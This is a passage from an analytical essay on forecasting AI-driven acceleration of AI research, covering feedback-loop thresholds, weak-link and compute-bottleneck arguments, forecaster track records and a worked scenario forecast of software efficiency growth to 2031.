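Forethought estimates r₁ at 1.2, and historical data suggest that each doubling of all inputs to hardware research doubled computing per dollar about five times, which gives an r₂ of about 5. With those numbers, the threshold for f is roughly 0.16. But the hardware inputs include laboratories and equipment as well as researchers. If research labour alone gives an r₂ of 2, the threshold rises to 0.31.

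Forethought estimates a 75% chance that the software and chip-design feedback loops together would produce accelerating growth, and about 90% if robots also build the chip factories. This growth can still start slowly because chips take longer to improve and produce than software. In one of Forethought's scenarios, growth begins at roughly the pace of 2020 to 2024 and becomes extremely fast only later.

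Chan and colleagues infer from Davidson and colleagues' model that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could overcome the bottlenecks created by tasks that are hard to automate. They add that nobody has good data on which tasks those will be.

### Weak links

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives the main economic argument that acceleration will be slow. It treats production as a set of tasks that all have to be done. Machines improve quickly at the tasks they take over, but people improve slowly at the rest, and those weak links limit total output.

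How much they hold it back depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If machines do a share s of the tasks and become infinitely productive, total output can rise at most by a factor of

(1 − s)^(σ/(σ−1))

when σ is below 1, all tasks start out equal and the remaining workers don't move between tasks. Automating 90% of tasks then raises output at most tenfold if σ is 0.5, but 10,000-fold if σ is 0.8. If σ is 0.2, output can't even double.

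Jones and Tonetti fit their model to American data and find that automation accounts for much of past growth. Productivity would hardly have risen since 1950, they find, if firms had stopped automating new tasks then. Growth accelerates in all their scenarios, eventually reaching at least 5% a year. But by 2040 output is only 4% higher than it would have been without the acceleration, and by 2060 only 19% higher.

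These figures are very preliminary. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks firms had automated in each period, and they call this the main weakness of their results. The past pace of automation may also be a poor guide to how quickly AI research will be automated. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The weak-link argument could still hold after a fast start, because a laboratory could automate most tasks in two years and then wait much longer for the last few.

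*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this race into the feedback model. Software growth accelerates in the long run if

λ × min(η, μ/(1−σ)) > β

η measures how fast effective computing grows as technology improves, and μ measures how fast the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks. The smaller of the two sets the strength of the feedback. If λ is 0.6, β is 0.5, η is 1 and σ is 0.5, growth accelerates only if the human-only share falls by more than about 0.42% for every 1% improvement in technology. A developer with plenty of computing power could therefore still see progress slow if it automated the remaining tasks too slowly.

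### Do experiments need more chips?

AI researchers test ideas by training models, so a million extra researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's version of this objection. If research labour and computing power complement each other, better software can speed up progress only until computing becomes the bottleneck. Epoch AI said it knew of no good estimate of how strongly the two inputs complement each other in AI research, but pointed out that labour and capital are often hard to substitute for each other elsewhere in the economy.

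The table shows the largest increase in research effort that an unlimited number of AI researchers could produce if computing accounts for two-thirds of research effort and the stock of chips is fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5-fold |
| 0.7 | 2.6-fold |
| 0.9 | 38-fold |
| 0.95 | 2,200-fold |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in general. If AI research were similar, extra researchers alone would hardly help.

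Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. They examined how the amount of computing per researcher changes when the price of computing changes relative to researchers' pay. If laboratories buy much more computing per researcher when its relative price falls, the two are good substitutes, but if the amount barely changes, laboratories need both.

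Labour and computing look like good substitutes if an experiment of a given size stays equally useful, but like strong complements if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Chan and colleagues conclude that in the second case, software alone could not drive an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

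Transformers helped large models much more than small ones, which is some evidence that experiments have to grow as leading models do. Better software doesn't remove this need by itself. If software makes all training twice as efficient, the developer can train a leading model twice as large, and an experiment at a tenth of that model's scale still uses as many chips as before.

However, researchers already predict the performance of large models from very small ones. Automated researchers might get better at this, or choose methods that need fewer trials. A laboratory can also change how it does research more over several years than in a month, so labour may replace computing more easily in the long run. That makes a permanent 1.5-fold limit seem too pessimistic, but it doesn't show that the limit disappears.

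Ho and Whitfill also made a calculation that allows for computing. In laboratories, computing grew at about 1.3 per year, research staff at 0.85 and software efficiency at 1.1. If computing accounts for two-thirds of research effort, total effort grew at

(2/3) × 1.3 + (1/3) × 0.85 = 1.15 per year

The return to all inputs together is then 1.1/1.15, or 0.96. But better software adds only AI labour, which accounts for a third of the effort, so with chips held fixed the feedback is about 0.32, far below the threshold of 1.

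Growth could still stay fast, because the stock of chips is not fixed. If AI did all the research labour and computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the same numbers would imply steady software growth of about 1.3 per year, slightly faster than the 1.1 in the data. The bottleneck would prevent runaway growth but allow fast sustained growth, at least until spending on chips slowed.

Experiments could settle more of this dispute than further arguments about other industries. Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning computing budgets to research teams. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper option, surveying managers about how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

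### How close is the feedback to sustaining itself?

Cunningham and colleagues also look for a threshold that a company could measure, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one score. If r is 1 and each 2.7-fold increase in software efficiency adds about 6.5 points to the index, acceleration can sustain itself when each point makes research at least 15% more productive.

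Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the real productivity gain has been about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when evidence that AI made engineers more productive was weak. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think that figure is probably too high, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only about 9% per point.

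The average may hide a recent increase. If productivity rose 1.3-fold over the first eight points and another 3.1-fold over the last eight, the later gain was about 15% per point, roughly at the threshold. But engineering is only part of research, so the productivity of research as a whole has probably risen less than fourfold. The data are consistent with a feedback loop that is getting stronger, but they don't show that it has become self-sustaining.

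A temporary burst of growth could also look like the start of a takeoff. Suppose training has two steps that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that step free, total efficiency only doubles. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts". Measured efficiency could grow faster than ever before during a spurt, but this would provide very little evidence about growth over the next five years.

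They also distinguish narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from broader ones that matter to the economy. If only the narrow ones accelerate, a forecast based on software efficiency might be accurate for software but not for the broader capabilities.

### What forecasters now expect

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to its September 2026 report *Research acceleration*. Recent trends make this plausible, though a company's goal is not an unbiased forecast. If METR's time horizons keep growing tenfold a year, they would rise from 27 hours in November 2026 to about 580 hours in March 2028, or three and a half months of full-time work. At the slower pace of 2019 to 2025, they would reach only about 130 hours. Chan and colleagues also extrapolate from recent growth that AI could do research projects of several months by mid-2028.

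In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. In August 2025, METR had asked experts and superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, whether growth in effective computing (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. These forecasts are compatible, since AI could automate research without tripling the pace of progress.

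In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. The speed of recent progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. Treating a burst of progress in one field as a sign of what will happen in others is reasonable for parts of AI research with quick, clear tests, but less convincing for choosing research directions.

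Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In the debate *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), he gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. These are different events, but if they are treated as one, the chance is roughly 10% a year until 2029 and then about 4% a year until 2040. On that reading, the yearly chance of fast feedback is highest in the next few years, and if it doesn't appear by then, there is probably a bottleneck that will take years to remove.

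The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, puts more weight on feedback. Its model, released in December 2025, uses the trend in time horizons to forecast when coding will be automated. Progress after that depends heavily on "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, because better taste produces more progress with the same chips. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* reduces this kind of question to a single inequality. It says the most important parameter cannot yet be measured and has no historical precedent. Erdil and Besiroglu disagree most with the AI Futures Project about that parameter, so more data on past growth may do little to resolve their disagreement.

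### Have cautious forecasts been too low?

Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of AI predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but Todd counted $100 billion by July. Todd, who was already more optimistic than most, forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of the year. They reached 94% by September, which is more than 30 times the forecast when both scores are converted to odds.

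This is good evidence that forecasters discounted recent growth too heavily, but weaker evidence about how much to correct the next forecast, because the errors were not independent. A single unexpected advance in training could raise mathematics scores, improve coding agents and bring in revenue, making many forecasts too low at once. Eighteen months of unusually fast progress may therefore reflect only a few separate surprises.

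The results also depend on when the scoring stopped. Revenue growth at both companies slowed in the autumn, so extending the rates of early 2026 to the end of the year would have produced forecasts that were too high. Todd's scoring therefore supports smaller discounts and a wider range on the high side, but not using the latest peak as the central forecast.

### A worked forecast

Suppose someone wants to forecast the average growth rate of AI software efficiency at leading developers from December 2026 to December 2031. The recent doubling time of 4.5 months gives a measured peak growth rate of 1.85 per year.

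The forecaster first allows for noise. The average from 2012 to 2023 was 1.04 per year, and more recent estimates differ by a factor of two. If real variation and measurement error are about equally large, the shrinkage factor is 0.5, and the best estimate is halfway between the peak and the long-run average, at about 1.45.

Some of that growth probably came from sources that can't continue at the same pace. Developers have shifted computing power to reinforcement learning, and their staff has been growing two- to threefold a year. Nobody has measured these effects well, so subtracting 0.2 per year for them is a judgement. The remaining rate is 1.25 per year, or a doubling about every seven months. Ho and Whitfill's figures imply a similar rate, 1.3, if AI does the research labour and the supply of chips keeps growing.

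The forecaster then has to allow for a change of regime. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI can do nearly all AI research by the end of 2028, a little below Clark's figure for a similar milestone. Forethought estimates a 50% chance that progress accelerates if this happens, so the chance of both is 25%. In that scenario, software grows at 1.25 per year for two years and then at an average of 5 per year for three, much slower than the tenfold acceleration that Chan and colleagues calculate. The forecaster also assigns a 25% chance to a slowdown in spending or ideas.

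| Scenario | Chance | Average growth rate (per year) | Improvement over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress slows | 25% | 0.8 | 55-fold |
| Recent progress roughly continues | 50% | 1.25 | 520-fold |
| Feedback accelerates progress | 25% | 3.5 | 40 million-fold |

The median growth rate is 1.25 per year, about a third below the measured peak. But there is a one-in-four chance that growth will average almost twice the peak for five years. The probability-weighted average is 1.7, which is close to the peak only because the fast scenario offsets the discounts.

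If the forecaster dropped both discounts because of Todd's results, the middle scenario would rise to 1.85 and the average to 2.0. Moving another 25% of the probability from the middle scenario to the fast one would raise the average to about 2.3. The forecast therefore depends more on the chance of feedback than on the exact size of the peak. So a trial that varied researchers' computing budgets would improve the forecast more than another few months of growth data.
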